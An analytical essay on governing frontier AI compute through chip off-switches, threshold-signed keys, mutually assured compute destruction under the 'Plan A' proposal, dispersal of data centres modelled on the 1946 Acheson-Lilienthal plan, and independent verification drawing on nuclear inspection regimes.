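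In a companion paper, Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which the hardware only proves compliance from those in which it enforces common rules that can be changed through signed updates. Automatic enforcement is faster, but it makes the update key extremely valuable. Whoever controlled it could raise the limit for a friend or lower it for a rival on every chip in the world, much as a captured Director-General could under the ISIA draft, and the hardware would make the change with no official in a position to refuse.

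FlexHEG is still a proposal, although another paper in the series suggested that such mechanisms could be in use by 2027. Some of the parts already exist. Chips reject basic software that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and some AI chips can produce a signed report of their own configuration. But an off-switch also needs the consent of the firms that make chips and the countries that buy them. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said its products had no kill switches and should not have any. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would help hackers. This is a strong objection to a switch with a single key, and splitting the key partly answers it.

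A power cut-off is cruder, because it stops harmless work along with everything else. But inspectors from a hostile country could understand a circuit breaker much more easily than a chip. To work, the breaker would also have to control the backup generators and batteries. Another weakness is that the grid belongs to the country where the data centre stands.

### Splitting a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give each holder one point on it: the first gets the height at *x* = 1, which is 10, the second gets 13 at *x* = 2, and the third gets 16 at *x* = 3. Any two holders can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders,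 one uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.)

Shamir's method has a drawback for a key used every day, because whoever reassembles the secret then holds all of it. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses a share of the key to compute a partial signature, and any *k* of these combine into one ordinary signature that a chip can check. Nobody assembles the full key, so a thief would have to steal *k* shares.

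A chip could instead check *k* separate signatures from *k* separate keys. This takes a little more work, but it records who signed, which many threshold schemes conceal. If the order was to stop a project, members could use that record to see which governments kept ordering halts that turned out to be baseless.

The internet's address system already uses a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which any *k* of *n* keyholders can together permit an action. A master key authenticates the system's records. At each of two sites in the United States, seven trusted people from around the world hold the means to unlock the device that contains the key, and at least three must take part. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed a signing ceremony by a few days. Users noticed nothing because the signatures already in use were valid for several more weeks. AI permits that lasted only three hours would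 expire during such a delay. The arrangement also falls short of a true threshold signature because the device contains the whole key.

### Keys that permit and keys that stop

A permission key lets the chips run, and a stop key halts them. Refusing permission also halts the chips. If four of five holders must sign each permit, any two can halt the chips by refusing to sign.

If a captor arrests the keyholders or cuts their communications, chips that need permits to run will stop, but chips that run until they receive a stop order will keep running. A captor who runs the data centre would also want to block stop orders from reaching the chips. But a stop order can work within seconds, while refusing a new permit stops the chips only when the last one runs out. A regime that expects captors inside the institution would probably want both kinds of key.

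It would also set different thresholds for approvals and halts. Suppose the five key holders are the institution and four states or groups of states. Four must approve a new training run, and any two can order a halt. The comparison below shows a captor's options under this rule and under one that requires three signatures for everything.

| Keys the captor controls | Four to permit, two to stop | Three to permit, three to stop |
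|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing alone | Nothing alone |
| 2 | Can halt a rival | Nothing alone |
| 3 | Can halt a rival | Can halt a rival and run its own project |
| 4 | Can halt a rival and run its own project | Can halt a rival and run its own project |

Someone who captured the institution and had a great power's help would hold two keys. Under the first rule, they could not authorise a forbidden project, so they could not start one openly. If one were already running, any two of the other three holders could halt it. A third captured key would still not be enough to authorise the project or to prevent the remaining two holders from halting it.

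The drawback is that the same two keys could halt a rival's harmless project. Halts that expire after a few days would reduce the damage, but the old permit should then revive automatically. If the project needed a fresh permit from four holders before it could restart, two captured holders could refuse and keep it closed long after the halt expired. Routine renewals should also take fewer signatures than the first approval, or the same two holders could shut down a lawful project by refusing to renew its permit. If two signatures were enough to renew, blocking a renewal would take four refusals.

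### How many keys should it take to stop a project?

Captors are one danger, and honest error is another. If each of *n* holders independently orders a halt with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is

P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. Suppose each of five holders stops a real danger with probability 0.7 and a harmless project with probability 0.05. These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured how well governments would judge AI projects.

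| Keys needed to stop | Real dangers stopped | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.12% |

In the second row, a two-key rule fails when fewer than two of the five holders act on a real danger. All five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and exactly one acts with probability 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 2.8%, so the rule works in the other 96.9% of cases.

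Even the three-key rule stops more dangerous projects and fewer harmless ones than a single holder, who would stop 70% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Which of the three rules is best depends on how rare dangerous projects are and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous project than to stop a harmless one. Suppose one project in 100 is dangerous. Requiring two keys instead of one misses another 2.8% of the dangerous projects but spares another 20.4% of the harmless ones, which are 99 times as common. One key is then better only if missing a dangerous project is more than about 710 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, and three keys are better than two only if it is less than about 16 times as bad.

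If a captor controls one of the five key holders and forbids it to act, the chance of stopping the captor's own project under the two-key rule falls from 96.9% to 91.6%. With two captured holders, it falls to 78.4%. The chance falls further under the three-key rule, to 65.2% with one captured holder and 34.3% with two. But under the two-key rule, a captor with one key can halt a harmless rival whenever any of the four honest holders makes a mistake, which happens 18.5% of the time, and a captor with two keys can halt the rival at any time.

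All these figures assume that the holders judge independently, which makes large groups look much too good. With 20 members and the 30% threshold in MSADS, a halt takes six votes. On the same inputs, the group would miss only about four real dangers in 100,000 and halt about three harmless projects in 10,000. It would lose that advantage if its members relied on the same intelligence report.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

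Plan A has fewer keyholders than MSADS and starts with two governments that expect each other to cheat. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released the plan on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's launch post, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by slowing its development.

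Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the enforcement scheme in late July in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve one another. They would open their research to each other but keep building data centres. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator to capture.

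But the deal itself might collapse. Arms control agreements often do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it, and the race they had postponed would go much faster.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the plan's own estimates to work out how much faster an intelligence explosion would be as compute grows. The world's stock of compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would speed up an explosion about fivefold. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, when even a daily permit might expire too late to stop it.

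The plan's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, which would return both to roughly where they started. Chips equal to each country's pre-deal stock would stay in "cold storage", out of the other's reach.

Kokotajlo would use two methods to let the United States and China disable each other's new chips. First, new American chips would need a code from China at regular intervals to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Second, new American data centres would be built in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and new Chinese ones in a country within America's reach, such as Canada. If the deal failed, each country could send troops to seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before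 the troops could take them, so nobody would have them. He thinks seizing the buildings would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in northern Virginia.

A violator whose data centres were destroyed could rebuild quickly if the chip factories survived. According to Forethought, Plan A therefore also puts chip factories and robots in special economic zones that the other side can easily destroy. By the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy.

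The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls MACD a version of MAIM. Under MAIM, states rely on whatever sabotage they can manage, while MACD has them build the means of destruction together, in advance, and away from their own cities. MACD also gives enforcement some limited redundancy. Either the American or the Chinese government can stop an American company that breaks the rules, but only China can stop a violation that the American government is behind.

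### Would a government use it?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches missiles expects missiles in return. Forethought observes that in MACD, the fear of retaliation would instead discourage countries from punishing a violation. If the United States began a forbidden intelligence explosion, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. The United States might count on China being too afraid to respond.

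Triggering MACD would have an enormous economic cost. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone receives a citizens' dividend. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend is pegged to compute and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A president who triggered MACD a few years later would destroy most of the population's income to prevent a danger that some experts would say was exaggerated.

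Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and thinks they should be, because he wants governments to use the switch only to stop something worse. When 80,000 Hours pressed him, he described how the threat might fail. In his scenario, a new American president is enthusiastic about AI, and companies say they have found a safe way to superintelligence. Other governments doubt it but aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States calls their bluff and goes ahead. He considers this much better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks and, by assumption, the other governments would think a good outcome likely.

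This is a fair comparison with having no deal at all, but it shows that the switch would weaken as the need for it grew. Each year the economy would depend more on compute, so governments would be more reluctant to destroy their chips. An intelligence explosion would also take less time, leaving them fewer days to decide. In the five-holder example, *p*, the chance that a holder acts against a real danger, would therefore fall every year.

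Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. An automatic response would be more credible, because no one could talk the systems out of acting. But it would also make the detection system worth capturing, because anyone who could feed it false evidence could destroy a rival's economy. And it would remove from the decision people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

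### What happens before destruction?

Critics of Plan A have also complained that it covers how to destroy data centres at length but says little about how governments should settle disagreements before that point. In an example Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours, a Chinese company develops a method that lets AI systems learn continually on the job, which would make them much more capable and might break existing safety techniques. The Americans object, but the Chinese regulator sees no problem. Washington might then threaten tariffs or other diplomatic penalties. If it were frightened enough, it would destroy the chips; otherwise the work would continue.

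Critics answer that governments could bargain like this without a treaty. A treaty is supposed to narrow the possible outcomes, for instance by naming a judge or a voting rule. Chinese or American leaders would want to know those rules before letting a rival cripple their economy. Such rules would also be hard to agree on, because one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would happily give a third country the deciding vote.

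The paper considers adding more structure but decides against it. It argues that open research and MACD would improve on the present situation even if governments had to muddle through each dispute, and it invites critics to suggest something better. The WTO's experience gives that decision some support, since the United States disabled its appeals procedure by blocking appointments. But the procedure had worked for more than two decades before that, and governments would find it harder to keep the peace if they threatened each other's economies over every new training method.

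A coded switch could allow a step short of destruction, because withholding a code can disable a chip without ruining it. The United States could stop the Chinese company's chips for three days while experts examined the method, then either restore the codes or escalate. This option could work against Plan A's aim of making the switch expensive to use. If a pause cost little, governments would probably order more of them, some for bad reasons.

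A government could also use the switch for unrelated coercion, by threatening to cut off the codes during a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan. Kokotajlo replies that a government would lose too much by destroying the chips to do it over a tariff. This is persuasive if both sides expect to lose about equally and both leaders weigh those losses, which a reckless president might not do. In the same interview, Kokotajlo suggested that Congress or the Supreme Court should oversee the president's powers over AI at home. A similar rule could require two branches of government to sign any order to stop the codes, so that one leader could not act alone.

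The losses might not be equal, either. By the plan's figures for 2040, which Forethought cites, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. The chips in cold storage would be divided 80%, 8% and 12%. After mutual destruction, China would fall from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it. That gives China a strong reason not to trigger the destruction and makes it easier for the United States to threaten it. Critics have also imagined a case in which China's economy depends less on AI chips, so China gains by destroying everyone's. Nobody can know today which country would be more dependent on them in 2040, but both governments would make their own estimates before signing, and either could refuse to sign.

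Kokotajlo's main reply is that MACD is supposed to restore the position before the deal, in which China was behind anyway. But he expects hard bargaining over who can destroy what, and told 80,000 Hours that it might prevent a good deal.

The lack of a clear warning signal may be the hardest of these problems. Radar can usually detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the others can see it too. But an intelligence explosion could look like ordinary research to some experts and like a catastrophe to others. A government might wait too long for them to agree, or use their disagreement to justify an attack it wanted to make for other reasons.

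Kokotajlo accepts much of this. His greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. He argues that public logs of AI research would let rival companies and foreign scientists challenge a developer's claims, so regulators would hear both sides. Slower progress, he adds, would give everyone more time to learn. He says anyone who still finds the risk too great should prefer shutting down advanced AI development entirely. Public logs and slower progress would make good judgements more likely, but they would not produce a signal that Washington and Beijing both had to accept.

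### Fewer chips, or more keyholders

Tom Davidson of Forethought has proposed an alternative that would make MACD less necessary. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, countries racing to build AI would first have to make the extra chips, which takes time. Forethought adds that a regime could switch from this approach to Plan A's later, but switching the other way would mean demolishing valuable data centres. Under Davidson's approach, each country would also have less to lose if the other used its off-switch, and so less to fear from coercion.

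Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is a very reasonable alternative. He prefers Plan A partly because governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of familiar ones, and a safe method might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one. Forethought acknowledges that better software would be more likely than chips to leak to secret projects, and is unsure which approach is safer. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's criticism as constructive. The day after the scenario's release, AI Futures Project's *Plan A* had listed research that could test whether it was feasible.

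More countries would probably join the race during the 2030s, and a two-sided switch would be hard to extend to them. Forethought argues that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within America's reach and others within China's. The United States could then stop only part of a European project and would have to trust China to stop the rest. If China and Europe were working together, the United States could not stop them at all.

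Giving every major power a stop code for every data centre would solve that problem, since any one power could then halt the project. But with five such powers and the invented error rate of 5%, they would halt 22.6% of harmless projects, and under MACD a wrongful halt might start a round of mutual destruction. Requiring two codes would cut that share to 2.3%, although the United States and China would then each need a partner to stop the other.

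## Where the computers stand and what a seizure would yield

A stop code works only if it reaches the chips, and the government best able to block it is that of the host state, where the chips are located. Before choosing sites, the regime's designers therefore have to ask what each possible host would gain by seizing the chips.

Verification is easier with few sites because inspectors can watch five data centres more closely than five hundred. If all lawful large-scale work happens at five known sites, any other big cluster of chips is a violation, whatever its owner claims to be doing with it. But concentration also makes each site more valuable, and if all the regime's compute stood in one place, the host country could seize it all at once. The MAGIC proposal suggests a neutral host such as Singapore. Such a country would probably not seize the compute itself, but it could not stop a great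 power from doing so.

### The plan of 1946

In early 1946, five consultants to the US State Department worked through the same problem for atomic energy in less than two months. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical firms. They reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State.

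Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a system of inspection but gave up on it. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for bombs after fairly small changes, so inspectors would have to guess at its owner's intentions. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as making medical isotopes in small reactors. Mining uranium would be illegal for anyone but the Authority, and illegal mining is much easier to establish than a secret purpose.

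In 1946 the important atomic plants (Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos) were all in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that other countries had no protection against them except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. It called for the Authority's charter to include a plan for spreading its plants and stockpiles so as to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. Strategy would decide which countries got a dangerous plant, and the host could then choose the site and use the electricity.

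They did not expect anyone to defend these plants, since a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. Instead, they relied on other countries having similar plants on their own soil, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others need not fall behind. If the Authority failed, it would break up into national programmes of roughly equal strength.

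The consultants also wanted to prevent a country that seized the Authority's plants from building bombs quickly. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, denature them by mixing in other isotopes that made them unsuitable for weapons. A country that seized the plants would then need a year or more to build enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. If it diverted denatured fuel from a single power reactor, it might need two or three years to make even a few. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries could use the time to prepare.

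*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists criteria for any adequate plan, and two of them closely fit this design. The plan should provide danger signals early enough for other nations to act, and it should leave a country such as the United States relatively secure even if the whole arrangement collapsed. The consultants planned for failure more openly than most designers of international institutions do.

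### What critics found wrong with it

The first public doubts concerned denaturing. The government published the plan on 28 March 1946, and within two weeks it had raised so many questions that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called the project's leading scientists together to assess how much safety the method gave. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, announced the meeting. The doubts had some basis, since the United States disclosed in 1977 that it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The consultants had themselves warned that new methods might overcome denaturing, though they thought this would take a very large effort.

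The plan also had no penalty for a country that seized a plant. The consultants left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Bernard Baruch added penalties, including one for seizing the Authority's property, and his attempt to exempt them from the veto became the main dispute with Moscow.

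The Soviet Union also had reason to be suspicious because the geographical balance would come only at the end of a long transition. The Authority would start by surveying and taking control of raw materials around the world, while American plants stayed where they were. Acheson's committee expressly left open when the United States would stop making bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

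Many Americans were more worried about giving away the secrets of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The consultants replied that the American monopoly would not last anyway, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

The talks reached a stalemate in May 1948 and ended in November 1949 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the talks had so many reasons to fail that removing one would not have saved them. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether dispersal would have worked. Dispersal itself was never tested, because none of the Authority's plants were built.

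### Five equal sites

The world's AI compute is now distributed about as unevenly as its atomic plants were in 1946. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of it, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It also reports that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000. These figures are based on Epoch AI's data on known AI supercomputers, so they miss many chips, and construction since then will have changed them. A treaty would need a new count that separates ownership from location, because Malaysia's police could seize an American company's data centre in Malaysia.

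Suppose an institution such as the IOCCR took over 1.4 million H100 equivalents. It could leave them where they were or divide them equally among five countries. For the first case, the table treats the 75%, 15% and 5% shares as locations. It compares what a host would gain under either arrangement by seizing everything on its territory, and how long the host and everyone else combined would each need for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the ISIA draft's limit.

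| Seizing host | Share seized | Share left to others | Host's time for the run | Others' time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, present pattern | 75% | 25% | 11 days | 33 days |
| China, present pattern | 15% | 85% | 56 days | 10 days |
| EU, present pattern | 5% | 95% | 167 days | 9 days |
| Any one of five equal hosts | 20% | 80% | 42 days | 10 days |

(The times assume that every chip works at full speed, as the ISIA's drafters did in their own estimate. Real runs would probably take at least twice as long. The others would also lose some time coordinating several sites.)

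As the computers are now distributed, the United States is the country most able to exploit a seizure. If it seized those on its territory, it would have three times as much compute as everyone else combined. If the compute were instead divided equally among five host countries, a host that seized its own site would have only a quarter of what the others held together, and no more than any one of them.

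But it also gives other governments something to seize. China's share would rise from 15% to 20%, and a country that has hardly any AI chips today might receive a fifth of the world's supply. If each host had a 2% chance of seizing its site in a given year, independently of the others, a single site would carry a 2% annual risk of losing all the compute, while five sites would carry a 9.6% risk of losing at least one. The average loss would be 2% of the compute per year either way, although fewer hosts might try to seize a smaller site.

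Dispersing the computers reduces the expected harm if the danger lies in one country having more compute than all the others, because seizing a fifth of the compute would then do much less than a fifth of the harm of seizing all of it. But if a fifth is enough to cause a catastrophe, dispersal makes a catastrophe almost five times as likely.

Equal shares of the compute would not balance power among the hosts either. If the five hosts were the United States, Britain, Japan, India and China, Beijing would probably count the first three as one bloc with 60% of the compute. The Soviet Union counted votes in much the same way in 1946. A host with its own chip designers and power stations could also make better use of a seized site than one without them.

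The institution could reach equal shares without shipping 770,000 chips out of America by putting all new chips elsewhere until the American share fell to 20%. This would happen once the world's stock had grown to 3.75 times its present size, which would take just under two years if the stock doubled every year. The consultants of 1946 likewise planned to leave the existing American plants in place and build similar ones abroad. The weakness of both plans is that the host with the largest share keeps its advantage during the years when trust is lowest.

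### Where the analogy breaks

A captured data centre can be used immediately, whereas anyone who seized a uranium plant still had much work to do before they had a bomb. Each of the five equal sites would have 280,000 chips, enough to reach the ISIA's training limit in about an hour. Even if the institution split its compute among a hundred sites, each could reach the limit in 20 hours. Dispersal can keep a host from outpacing the rest of the world, but not from training a model past the limit.

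Matching the seizure would not restore safety the way matching a nuclear arsenal can. Once two countries can each be sure of destroying the other after being attacked, further warheads add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. A lead of a few months might keep growing, especially if AI systems had begun to improve themselves. The other hosts could respond by training their own advanced systems, but if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, four more hurried projects would increase that danger. They would do better to use their larger share of the computers to strengthen their defences, and to press the host to return the site.

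Unlike plutonium, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a common ten-gigabit-per-second link could send abroad in under half an hour. The host might therefore steal the institution's best model months before it seized anything, without giving the unmistakable signal on which the 1946 plan relied. It would still need chips to run the stolen model, so the distribution of compute would limit how many copies it could run. The institution could also keep the same model at all five sites so that no seizure would deprive the others of it, but spies would then have five places to steal it from.

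Chips break, and they need spare parts, software fixes and a great deal of electricity, so a host cut off from suppliers would lose capacity month by month. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. But Meta finished its run, and a host that had stockpiled parts could presumably finish one too. An embargo is therefore more useful against a government that plans to keep the site for years than against one that needs it for only six weeks.

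Remote disabling could matter more than all of this. If the off-switches worked, the host would gain only chips it could not use, and the regime could put its computers almost anywhere. Chips that need permits to run are the closest AI equivalent of denatured fuel, because they are harmless in other hands until someone defeats the lock. Experience with denaturing suggests that the regime should not rely on such a lock alone. Siting is a useful second safeguard because, even if a design flaw let the host defeat the lock, the other 80% of the chips would still be elsewhere.

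### Making a seized site less useful

Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to recruit its staff from many countries. At a data centre, foreign engineers could notice preparations for a seizure and warn their governments, then refuse to work for the new owners. But the host might be able to replace them. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal company in July 1956, most of the company's foreign pilots walked out. Many in London and Paris expected traffic to stop, but Egypt found replacements and kept the ships moving. A government that had trained its own engineers at the site could likewise keep a seized data centre running, perhaps with help from the AI systems it had just taken.

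As the consultants described, multinational guards can delay a host's army by hours at most, and a government may tell them to leave. Egypt did this to the UN force in Sinai in May 1967. Still, a host that has to overpower soldiers from ten countries would struggle to present the seizure as a safety inspection. A few hours could also be enough for the guards to erase the keys and model weights.

Treaty immunity is cheaper but offers weaker protection. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects the organisation's property from search, confiscation and expropriation, and an AI treaty could copy that wording. But embassies had similar protection in November 1979, when militants overran the American embassy in Tehran, and the Iranian government later approved the seizure. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but they were held for 444 days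 in all. Immunity would mainly help other states agree quickly that a seizure was illegal, which would be useful if they had to vote on a response.

Splitting control of the weights among several countries would protect the model rather than the machines. The simplest method is to encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any *k* of the *n* countries can rebuild it together, and no host could read a stored copy on its own. A running model is more exposed, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights. The institution could go further and keep different layers of the model in different countries, each passing its results to the next. If the sites circled the globe, light in a fibre-optic cable would take at least a fifth of a second to complete each loop, and the model would need one loop for every word or part of a word. An answer of a thousand such pieces would take over three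 minutes. Any one host could also stop the model for everyone by shutting down its layers.

Reserve capacity would let the other sites absorb the loss of one. If each of the five equal sites normally used only 80% of its chips, the remaining four could take over all the work of a seized site by running at full capacity. Hospitals and banks in the rest of the world would keep their AI services, so the host would have less to bargain with. However, a fifth of some very expensive hardware would sit idle, and governments would be tempted to use it. A reserve of this size would not help under the present distribution of computers, because the rest of the world could not replace the American 75%.

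Current proposals cover these safeguards unevenly. Besides its off-switches, MSADS could include built-in means of destroying the chips, but it does not specify which countries would host the compute and mentions neither multinational guards nor treaty immunity. AI 2040 Plan A is more specific about location. It would leave a violator's new data centres within its rival's reach, whereas the 1946 plan would have left each host country in control of the facilities on its own territory.

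Abecassis and colleagues consider a smaller project, a partnership of countries other than the United States and China. They advise it to use as little compute as possible that is located in non-member states or under foreign ownership. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each, which could give such a partnership several sites from the start. Using compute that members host and own would reduce the risk from Washington and Beijing, but not from a member that seized the site on its own soil. Scher and colleagues discuss how to locate existing chips and bring them under monitoring, which any plan for dispersal would have to do first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions 2024 work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control.

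Most of the existing training centres that MSADS would merge are in the United States, so without a rule on location, the regime's compute could become even more concentrated in one country in the first years than it is now. The charter could follow the advice of 1946 and fix the distribution in advance, for instance by forbidding any host to hold more than a quarter of the institution's chips after a certain date. The United States would have to accept that limit while it still held three-quarters of them.

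## Separate eyes: how states could check without relying on the institution

Every government would soon know if soldiers seized a data centre. But a director could secretly train a forbidden model there and report that all was well, and members with no other source of information would see no reason to use their votes or off-switches.

To act independently, states need evidence the institution has not filtered, and experts who can interpret it. Nuclear arms control offers three working models: the network that monitors for nuclear tests, the double inspection of European nuclear plants, and the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other.

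### Sending everyone the data

Most of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 already works, although the treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations measure tremors in the ground, others record underwater sound or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest test the air for radioactive particles and gases.

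The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, with digital signatures that would reveal tampering. Analysts there work out where and when each event happened and flag those that look natural. Member states can get both the analysts' lists and the raw readings, and many have national centres to study them. The treaty leaves it to the states, rather than the organisation, to judge whether a country has tested a bomb. Once the treaty is in force, a state could request an inspection based on the network's data, its own intelligence or both. The Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and 30 of its 51 members would have to agree.

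If someone captured the Vienna office and removed an explosion from the lists, members could still find it in the raw readings. Outsiders can also use open data to correct a powerful state. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a tremor was a Russian nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside government studied recordings from several countries and placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. By November a panel advising the CIA had agreed that it was not a nuclear test.

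Each state draws its own conclusions, but mostly from the same readings, and the host country operates each station. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations that detect radioactivity stopped sending data. A host could not hide a large underground explosion this way, because stations abroad would record it too. AI is harder to monitor because a training run produces no shock wave that other countries could detect. An AI regime would need sensors inside data centres, and the host could cut off any of them.

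### Two inspectorates in one plant

Both the IAEA and Euratom, whose inspectors work for the European Commission, inspect civil nuclear plants in the European Union. This arrangement arose from a dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom alone would amount to West Germany and its allies inspecting themselves. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA also inspects plants in the member states without nuclear weapons and draws its own conclusions.

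Plant operators record every movement of uranium and plutonium and report it to the Commission, which passes the accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. To save money, the two bodies agreed in 1992 to share equipment and, for some tasks, to send one inspector instead of one each.

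Anyone who captured Euratom's inspectorate would still have to fool the IAEA, which has different managers and the right to make its own measurements. The two bodies reach separate conclusions, but they share some of their evidence. The IAEA receives its accounts through the Commission, and both bodies may watch a container through the same camera.

Rivalry between Brazil and Argentina helps keep ABACC, their joint agency for nuclear accounting, independent. Both countries had begun secret enrichment programmes under military rule. In 1991 they agreed that each country's inspectors would check the other's plants. Most of these inspectors have jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and join ABACC's missions as needed, so each government has experts who know the other's plants at first hand. If someone captured ABACC's small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, those experts could still warn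 their governments.

The two governments could agree to ignore each other's violations. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting as well, usually on joint visits and often with shared equipment. But a second inspectorate helps little if the plant's owner keeps both from seeing the equipment. In 2004 Brazil refused to remove panels that hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, because it wanted to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA settled for seeing the pipes and valves around the centrifuges. Inspectors could face the same problem at AI companies, which would have at least as many secrets to protect.

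### What a state can see from outside

The first arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, had no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other remote sensing, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow called it a space-tracking station until 1989, when it admitted the violation.

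A state could look for AI projects in the same way, although it would learn less from a picture of a data centre than from one of a radar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Two others, whistle-blower programmes and interviews with staff, work best if the inspected country cooperates. Only the sixth, national intelligence, is designed to work without that cooperation.

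| Sign | What a state could learn alone | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and cooling | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Sites underground or spread among ordinary buildings |
| Electricity use | Whether a site could run many AI chips | Which programs the chips are running |
| Chip shipments | How many chips a country has bought | Smuggled chips and those made at home |
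| Whistle-blowers and spies | A project's purpose, sometimes with documents | Whatever a small, loyal team keeps to itself |

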